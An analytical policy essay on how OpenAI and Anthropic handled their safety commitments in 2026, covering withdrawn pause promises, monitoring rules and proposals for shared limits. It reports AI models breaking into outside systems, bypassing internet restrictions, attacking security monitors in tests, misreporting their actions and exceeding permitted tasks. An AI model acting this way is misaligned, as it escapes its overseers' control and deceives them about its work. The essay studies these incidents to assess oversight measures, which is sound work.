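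He may well be right, but the promise was meant for exactly that situation. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that complying with the higher levels might take research breakthroughs, and that it would pause if it couldn't comply. The difficulty of the safeguards makes the promise harder to keep, but a pause is still possible because a company can stop training without anyone's help.

Anthropic's decision therefore rests mostly on its last reason, that a lone pause would do harm. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In the policy, it acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in the July 2026 version. The key premise was a forecast, and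 there was little to test it against until the training pauses later that year.

Karnofsky expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff, which is plausible. Williams and Freund accept the general problem but think a pause could also have been a credible warning that prompted others to act. Both effects could occur together, and which was stronger would probably depend on how convincing the evidence of danger was when Anthropic paused.

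The two explanations from inside the company are also in tension. In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem, which suggests that developers would all hold back if each could trust the rest. Karnofsky doesn't think today's environment works this way, because some companies would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, better assurances between developers might not be enough, and Anthropic's recommendations to the industry would depend heavily on governments. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

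### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky himself had been pushing for the change since February 2025, mainly because he thought the old policy was doing harm inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one could be extremely damaging to the business, and Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were still below the thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

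This is rare first-hand evidence of how an expensive response can affect the finding that triggers it. It also supports a different remedy, in which Anthropic could have kept the response and had an outsider make the finding. Karnofsky was wary of relying on outside reviewers so soon, because few organisations are both qualified and free of ties to Anthropic, and the company would have little recourse if a reviewer was unfair.

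He also argues that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The filters met that standard, but security against the best-funded states wasn't achievable, so staff could only try long shots or hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. In his view, most of the old policy's force came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that its leaders had publicly backed a goal, and a roadmap can have the same effect, though he admits this remains an open question.

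He thought that waiting until the last moment to revise the policy would have looked worse, and that the moment might come soon. He also considered leaving the old policy in place until Anthropic had to use the escape clause. He decided against it partly because staff would have been working to two incompatible plans. Another reason was that he expected using the clause to cause no public alarm and to show other developers that they could scrap a promise once it became inconvenient, though revising the policy early may show them much the same thing.

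### A promise withdrawn before it fell due

Critics were angrier about what Anthropic's staff had led them to believe than about the new policy. Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. thezvi quotes a reply in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

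Another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that a commitment is only useful if people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. He believed Anthropic had used this one to recruit safety-minded staff, dismiss criticism and argue for voluntary measures when governments were considering stricter rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the policy had played some part in recruitment and that many staff, himself included, had shown poor judgment in making it sound ironclad, but he disputed the point about regulation.

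A promise can attract recruits and goodwill before it has to be kept. These early benefits make the promise time-inconsistent, because the developer has less reason to keep it once it has received them. People who relied on what Anthropic's employees told them can fairly complain that the company broke its word, even though it only changed its written policy.

The accusation that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it was about to take effect has become more convincing since February. The old policy required at least ASL-4 security once a model could double the pace of AI progress. METR assessed the company's models as of 15 July and could neither establish nor rule out that they had reached this threshold. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed if it was in that kind of doubt. If Anthropic had agreed with METR, the promise would probably have taken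 effect within five months of its removal.

The defenders' best point is that openly revising a promise is better than quietly breaking it. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to think Anthropic was right to be open about a promise it was unlikely to keep, and they value the new reports. thezvi also thanks the company for announcing the change in advance, and Habryka thinks it was right to abandon the policy because the policy had always been unworkable. So even the harshest of these critics wanted Anthropic to lose some trust for having made the promise, but didn't want it to pause merely because it had said it would.

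How much trust others lost is hard to measure. thezvi asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't, and Williams and Freund fear that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. These are predictions, and a company that weakened its policy afterwards might have done so anyway. One commenter on the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion questioned Karnofsky's consistency because he had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. That report already recommended an escape clause, so his position had changed less than its title suggests.

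### Was this correlated stress?

Several of the pressures reported at the time affected more than one developer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to thezvi, who adds that the *Wall Street Journal* also attributed the change to competition. Chris Painter of METR thought risk assessment methods weren't keeping up with the models. The political climate had changed for every American developer.

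These pressures partly meet the three tests for correlated stress. They were shared, and competition probably made a pause more expensive, though nobody has published figures. It is less clear whether they weakened enforcement. The federal government had lost interest in safety rules, but employees, journalists and former supporters still criticised Anthropic.

Anthropic withdrew the promise under gradual pressure, without a sudden event forcing it to. Thomas recalls staff discussing a similar policy as early as January 2025, and Karnofsky writes that the political disappointment was no longer new by the time of the change. thezvi mentions a confrontation between Anthropic and the Department of War, the US defence department, but doesn't present it as a cause, and the drafts go back much further.

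The five-developer model leaves this possibility out, because its developers choose only whether to keep or break a promise after the trigger has been met. Anthropic had the easier option of amending its promise early. A waiting period would have made that option less useful. If amendments that weakened the policy had taken 180 days to come into force, the old promise would have lasted until 23 August 2026, more than five weeks after the date for which METR assessed the models.

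## What OpenAI and Anthropic did in the second half of 2026

The events of July and August 2026 came closer than any earlier episode to testing an if-then commitment in practice. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had reached outside systems during tests. In August, OpenAI found that its next model might have reached the highest cyber threshold in its framework, at which it had promised to halt development. By the end of that month, both companies had stopped some of their training, six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

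### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had never placed a model at "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level for cyber attack. Its staff had concluded this only the night before. The framework promised public information only about major releases, so it did not require OpenAI to make this announcement.

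OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, though the framework's word is "halt".

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra jobs remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, said staff could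 not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first, and a programme for defenders would follow. By the end of the month OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

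The case for release was reasonable but far from conclusive. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 attempts, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, there would be about an 83 percent chance that at least one got past the refusals, though it would still face OpenAI's filters and monitoring. OpenAI also ran tests designed to provoke a model into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of them and Astra in none.

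In simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, however, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two sets of tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be right. The framework doesn't specify what score is sufficient, so the decision depended on OpenAI's judgment.

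### Did OpenAI owe a halt?

The version of the framework in force dated from April 2025. Its main clauses on a Critical model compare with OpenAI's conduct as follows:

| What the framework provided | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new controls and let other work continue | Depends on dates and on the meaning of "specified" |
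| Add safeguards during development once a model has reached Critical or OpenAI forecasts that it will | Isolated the work, restricted network access and monitored Astra's use of tools | Yes, by its own account |
| Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk before release | Judged its safeguards sufficient and limited the advanced cyber functions | Yes, in its own judgment |
| Adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, subject to three conditions | Did not invoke the clause | Clause not used |
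| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced an update on 18 August but made the finding under the old text | No, but this was a forecast and not a promise |

The first row, which contains the duty to halt, matters most. The duty appears in a column headed "safeguard guidelines" and lasts until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". On a strict reading, OpenAI had to stop all work on Astra as soon as it found the model to be Critical, and wait until it had written that standard. On a loose reading, the controls it drew up in August were that standard, so it may not have had to halt at all. Either way, this clause only requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards, and a different clause requires it to put them in place.

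Whether OpenAI broke its promise also depends on when it made its finding, and outsiders know only when OpenAI announced it. On 7 August OpenAI had only a doubt, and the framework has no rule requiring a halt on a doubt alone. By 1 September it had a finding, but also safeguards that it considered good enough. If its staff reached the finding around that day, OpenAI was probably never required to halt. If they were already confident in mid-August, when some Astra training could still run, OpenAI broke its promise on the strict reading.

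I'd be wrong to call the promise kept or broken on this evidence.

At least by its own account, OpenAI seems to have met its duty to add safeguards, but we can't tell whether it met its duty to halt. There was no full halt after the proof came, and the large run had restarted four days before it.

Much of the difficulty arose because OpenAI put off writing the Critical standard in April 2025. It had almost 16 months to write one before the doubt about Astra arose. Because it hadn't, its staff were defining adequate safeguards while deciding whether a model needed them, and each week of delay held up their colleagues' research. A standard written in 2025 would probably have contained mistakes, but outsiders could have compared OpenAI's actions against it.

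### A new practice without a new framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. It doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December, so it is unclear whether that version will keep the duty to halt.

In November OpenAI described new safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. The reviews are a better default than the old framework's, because a model does not advance until it passes. But the practice exists only in a blog post, so OpenAI could drop it without amending any policy.

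OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act. The older framework sets out OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. As with Anthropic's two documents, this split makes it harder to know whether a regulator could enforce the duty to halt.

### A pause after 30 minutes

The clearest new commitment of these months concerns what a model does rather than what it can do. OpenAI's monitoring works in stages:

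1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up something worrying.
4. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
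5. Unless those teams can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An unresolved doubt therefore leads to a pause, and staff who want to continue must show that nothing is wrong. The oil-sharing treaty had no such default in 1979, and governments could avoid acting by asking for more study.

The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered everything else Astra does with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute (the computing power models use to produce output) of the work it covers. At that rate, a job that needs 100 units to run needs another 20 to monitor, so monitoring uses a sixth of the total, rather than "a fifth of the machine", as Constantin put it. OpenAI's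 other computing does not have this overhead.

OpenAI had a strong reason to accept this downside. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week late. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is a fairly easy test, since the engineers already knew what had happened.

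On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started to review it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, until someone stopped it by hand. The run had failed to stop automatically as expected, which left people confused about whether it should stop at all, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

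The 30-minute rule covers only the highest-priority alerts, so it may not have applied. If it did, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours, less than five weeks after announcing the rule. The rule seems to be meant for exactly this sort of case, in which a model reaches the internet against its developer's restrictions.

OpenAI's response was much broader than the rule required. It abandoned that model and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

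OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a job's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to ITHome's summary of the November post. But in September people also hesitated over whether to stop, which a faster control doesn't fix. OpenAI could instead have the system stop the job when the 30 minutes run out, unless a named person has recorded why the alert is false.

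### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

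The framework may have played some part, since it requires safeguards against a misaligned model as well as against malicious users. But OpenAI presented the decision as a choice based on its own standards, and there is no published score at which a model becomes too deceptive to release. The decision is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety, but weaker evidence about the next model, because outsiders can't tell whether the same test results would lead to the same decision. thezvi notes that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

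### Anthropic stops without a trigger

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and no longer included a promise to pause, so it did not oblige the company to stop after its own incidents. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July and attributed them to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. It then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and its internal ones briefly, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

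Anthropic also stopped its riskiest reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of the work had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual check or a better classifier, according to a Russian report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

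Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on security and partly on two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It now requires outside testers to use secure environments without internet access and to monitor those environments continuously.

Unlike OpenAI's 30-minute rule, Anthropic's new classifier doesn't depend on a person deciding to stop. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. The trading halts of March 2020 were also automatic. A false alarm ends only one task, so Anthropic can automate the decision. Pausing a whole training run is much more expensive, which may be why OpenAI gave that decision to people.

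Anthropic announced a larger step on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

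This fits awkwardly with Anthropic's argument in February that a developer that stops alone may do more harm than good. The two are compatible, because a six-week delay is much shorter than the pause of perhaps years that Karnofsky feared. But the delay suggests that Anthropic could have kept a promise of brief pauses instead of withdrawing the promise altogether.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. This is an if-then rule, and it is well designed in some respects. The trigger is the existence of a new model, so nobody has to interpret an ambiguous test, and the wait has a fixed length. But outsiders can't see when a model is ready or when researchers start using it. An auditor with access to Anthropic's usage logs could check both. Because the wait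 is an experiment, Anthropic can also end it without breaking a promise.

### Written rules and decisions made on the day

| Response | Written basis | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some reinforcement learning | None announced | Two weeks |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of new controls | Framework's duty to add safeguards during development | Varied by job |
| OpenAI holds its largest run | Possibly the same duty | Until 28 August |
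| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber functions | Framework's duty to have sufficient safeguards before release | No fixed end |
| OpenAI stops the run of 20 September | Possibly the 30-minute rule | Permanent for that model |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | None announced, though an assumption in its safety case had failed | Up to 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal standards | No fixed end |
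| Anthropic stops risky training environments | None | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | None | At least six weeks |

The written rules mostly led to conditions for continuing work, while the broadest stops came from decisions managers made at the time. Managers chose when to stop work, what to include and when to resume, so outsiders would have had no grounds to complain if the stop had lasted two days instead of two weeks.

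A defender of discretion could argue that the companies were responding to dangers they hadn't foreseen when they wrote their frameworks. A model's escape from a test wouldn't have met any capability threshold, so a company that acted only on its written triggers would have carried on. This is a good argument for letting companies do more than their commitments require, but it doesn't justify leaving the minimum to their discretion too.

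OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption failed on 20 September, and OpenAI chose to pause. A developer could make such a pause mandatory by promising that whenever an assumption in a safety case proves false, everything that relies on that assumption will stop until an outside reviewer accepts a new case.

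### Costs, and dates that outsiders can't check

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It needed computing power for monitoring and had to rebuild the systems its researchers use to train models. The safeguards on Astra can also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and they stop a flagged task altogether when it comes through the programming interface that businesses use, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security.

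Outsiders can't easily check how much either company stopped. OpenAI described its two-week pause only afterwards and without exact dates. The pause was over by 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August, before the doubt about Astra arose. The 11 days in September run from the incident to the restart, but OpenAI decided on the general pause after it had stopped the first run, so most of its work may have stopped for less time. Anthropic's delay is even harder to verify, because it is the difference between a start date in January and an earlier plan that only the company has seen.

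In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR, which will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. They can get access to source code, monitoring systems and the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. With that access, an evaluator may soon be able to measure the time between an alert and the pause that follows. It would help if OpenAI also let them publish a log of when each pause started and ended and what it covered.

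### How hard a test this was

The shock hit several developers at once. ITPro reports that the same outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so developers can share a weakness through a supplier as well as through similar models. But the other two conditions for correlated stress were largely missing.

Pausing probably put each company at less of a disadvantage than usual, because the other was losing time too, though they hadn't arranged this. Both also had a selfish reason to stop, since another escape could have brought lawsuits and lost customers. Outside pressure grew as well. European regulators were in talks with both companies by the end of August, and in November California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a "loss of control". This looks like the case in the five-developer model where a public disaster raises the penalty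 for carrying on.

None of the stops lasted long enough to show whether either company would give up its lead if safety required it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

An invented example shows how a six-week delay could postpone a dangerous model by only a few days. Suppose research on existing models makes up for two-thirds of the lost time, which leaves 14 days. If Anthropic had only a one-in-five chance of building the dangerous model first by a clear margin without the delay, the average postponement is 2.8 days. The forecasters may have reasoned differently. Their estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to make the next model safer, so the delay could still be worthwhile if the security work succeeds.

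Other developers kept releasing models. In late October, the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web. Mistral was one of the Seoul signatories that still had no framework on METR's list in December 2025. On 1 December, the day after Amodei's announcement, Amazon released Ergo, another model whose weights anyone can download, The Rundown AI reported.

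## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some frameworks include *rival-conditional commitments*, promises whose force depends on what other developers do. These are meant to deal with the possibility that rivals carry on while one developer stops. One kind loosens if a rival is careless, and the other applies only if rivals are careful or far behind.

### When a rival's release loosens the promise

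OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. When it announced the clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would then have to meet three conditions:

- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
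- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

The clause is still in force, because OpenAI hasn't yet published a replacement for its April 2025 framework.

The last condition limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 4. OpenAI may drop to 5. If the rival has the same clause, it can't use it to drop to 3, because it would have to stay above OpenAI's 5. Two developers with this clause therefore can't use it to keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, although a third developer that has promised nothing could lead both to lower theirs. The second condition is weaker, because once attackers can use the rival's model, OpenAI can easily argue that loosening its own safeguards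 adds little risk.

Meta and Google DeepMind built the comparison with rivals into the trigger. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised a halt only for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. Google DeepMind has compared its models with "widely available" ones, and its April 2026 threshold for cyber attack still depends on "additional" harm, which excludes harm that another model would have caused anyway. A developer using such a test can find that its model is below the threshold, without having to suspend a promise and explain why.

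Comparing each new model with those already available can also let danger build up gradually. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it adds 10 units of harm to what the best available model already makes possible. Five developers release models in turn, each adding 4. None crosses the threshold, but together they have added 20. A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for novel weapons, which compares a model with the best models of 2023.

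Some comparison with rivals' models is reasonable, since holding back a model does little good if anyone can download one just as dangerous. But a rival that runs its model on its own computers can still withdraw it or improve its filters. If both developers use each other's model as an excuse, neither will do so. A developer could therefore restrict the comparison to models whose weights are already public.

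### When a rival's conduct activates the promise

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains three promises about competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic has concluded are over its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
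| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

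In the first two scenarios, Anthropic isn't bound by the promise if it is unsure about its rivals. If it doesn't know whether a rival is close behind, it lacks clear evidence of a lead, and if it can't inspect a rival's security, it lacks strong evidence that the rival is safe. In May 2025 it followed the opposite rule. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgment.

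The promises are weakest when several developers reach the threshold together. Suppose Anthropic concludes in March that its next model is highly capable. It has a clear lead, so it delays the model while it works on containment. In May two rivals reach the same level. One has excellent safeguards, while the other stores its weights carelessly and barely monitors its model.

The first promise lapses in May, because Anthropic no longer has a lead. The second never takes effect, because it requires strong safety measures at *all* the relevant competitors. The third might lead Anthropic to copy the careful rival's monitoring, but it doesn't require a delay. If all three companies had reached the threshold on the same day, Anthropic would never have had a duty to delay. Under the policy, Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases like this, so a pause would depend on what its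 managers decided at the time.

The second promise therefore depends most on the least careful developer. If each rival has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do, as the condition requires, is 64 percent with two rivals and 33 percent with five. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival's safeguards.

Anthropic avoids promising an open-ended halt because it fears losing influence to careless rivals. That fear doesn't explain why promises that depend on what rivals do include no minimum delay.

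The second promise creates another problem if several developers copy it. Suppose two of them have highly capable models, and neither can yet make a strong argument that its models are safe. Each would delay if the other had strong safeguards, but neither does, so both carry on. To avoid this, they need a way to commit at the same moment.

### Assurance contracts

An *assurance contract* takes effect only once enough others have signed, so a developer can use one to offer to halt without the risk of halting alone.

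Suppose a developer that halts loses 6, minus 1 for every other developer that also halts, because it then falls less far behind them. Each halt also gives each of the five developers a gain of 1, because it reduces the risk of a disaster that would hurt them all. The earlier five-developer model left out this shared gain.

| Developers that halt | Net result for each that halts | Net result for each that carries on |
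|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | – |

The five developers face a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off if they all halted, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. If the other four halt, for example, a developer gets 4 by carrying on and 3 by halting.

A contract that takes effect only when all five developers have signed makes signing the better choice, because each developer gets 3 if everyone signs and 0 if it refuses and nobody halts. But any one developer can block the agreement. A contract that needs only four signatures would still take effect if one developer refused, and the four signers would gain 1 each. The fifth would get 4, though, so each developer would rather be the one that stays out. With only three signatures, halting isn't worth it for the signers.

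The contract also needs a penalty, because once all five have halted, a developer that secretly restarts gains 1. A deposit larger than 1, which the developer would forfeit if caught, removes the temptation.

A public statement such as "I will stop if you stop" leaves out most of what a conditional promise needs to work, starting with a *shared trigger*. If one developer promises to halt when AI progress has doubled and the other when a model can take over a test network, either could have to stop months before the other.

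These promises also need verification. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in August 2026 only afterwards, so a rival waiting to see OpenAI stop would have kept working throughout. An auditor with access to both companies' computing records could have confirmed the pause as it happened.

Finally, the developers need a *common start* to the halt. If each waits for proof that the other has stopped, neither will go first. If one goes first and the other takes 14 days to confirm it and follow, the first loses two weeks. A fixed date and time prevents that loss, just as a single index lets all the American stock exchanges halt together. The developers would also need to agree in advance on how the halt ends, or the first to restart would gain an advantage.

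### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported more than 1,200 signers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording.

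The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies would welcome a common limit. But it doesn't commit anyone to anything. The signers acted as individuals, and they asked for the means to slow down without proposing when to use them.

### A common limit based on perplexity

The most specific proposal for a shared trigger came on 22 November from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

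To calculate perplexity, researchers run a model on text it hasn't seen before, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower scores are better. For example, if a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50 and 25 percent, its log-perplexity on them would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04.

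OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as in the example, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent. At about 0.76, or 47 percent, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

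That uncertainty is the best argument for his proposal. A threshold for a particular ability protects only against dangers that someone anticipated, whereas a limit on perplexity would stop developers before they found out what the next model could do. A developer could also program a training run to calculate its own perplexity and stop at the limit.

But the proposal doesn't yet contain a trigger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. He also didn't specify what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

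Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure too, most of which Pachocki acknowledges. One is that developers can't easily compare their scores. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which other companies don't have, and developers also divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft is an exception, because it has access to OpenAI's test data and splits text in the same way. It reported a score of 0.819, about the same as that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, suggested measuring prediction per byte instead and using new test data that everyone can share.

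A bigger weakness is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could have built almost every reasoning model of the next three years without breaking the agreement. A limit on perplexity alone could also lead developers near the limit to move their money into reinforcement learning.

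The lowest score any model could reach is also unknown. As models approach it, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a limit that looks only slightly looser could be much more dangerous.

Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows a remedy. Developers could agree to stop when a model reaches the perplexity limit or a set score on an index of benchmarks, whichever comes first. An outside evaluator would have to keep the test texts secret, because a developer that trained on them would get a misleadingly good score.

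A common limit would constrain the leading developers first. If the limit were 0.70, OpenAI would reach it well before Microsoft, which could catch up while OpenAI waited. OpenAI's proposal is a little more credible because it could reduce the company's own lead. But OpenAI hasn't given up anything yet, because no one has specified the limit.

### A waiting period for every developer

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then between governments, including China's. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and OpenAI also committed to letting evaluators in. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators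 everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei made the idea more specific on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An expert agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds if safety hasn't improved to match. The agency would set those thresholds, and he suggested no values.

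This would be a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Its effect would depend on how much AI research relies on the newest model. Anthropic took 134 days to get from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. If no work on a successor could start without the new model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen that cycle by 45 to 67 percent. Researchers could keep working with older models, though, so the actual delay would be shorter.

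The law would have to define "much more capable", or a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. A developer could also use the exemption for safety to avoid the wait, because the same experiment often helps with both safety and capability.

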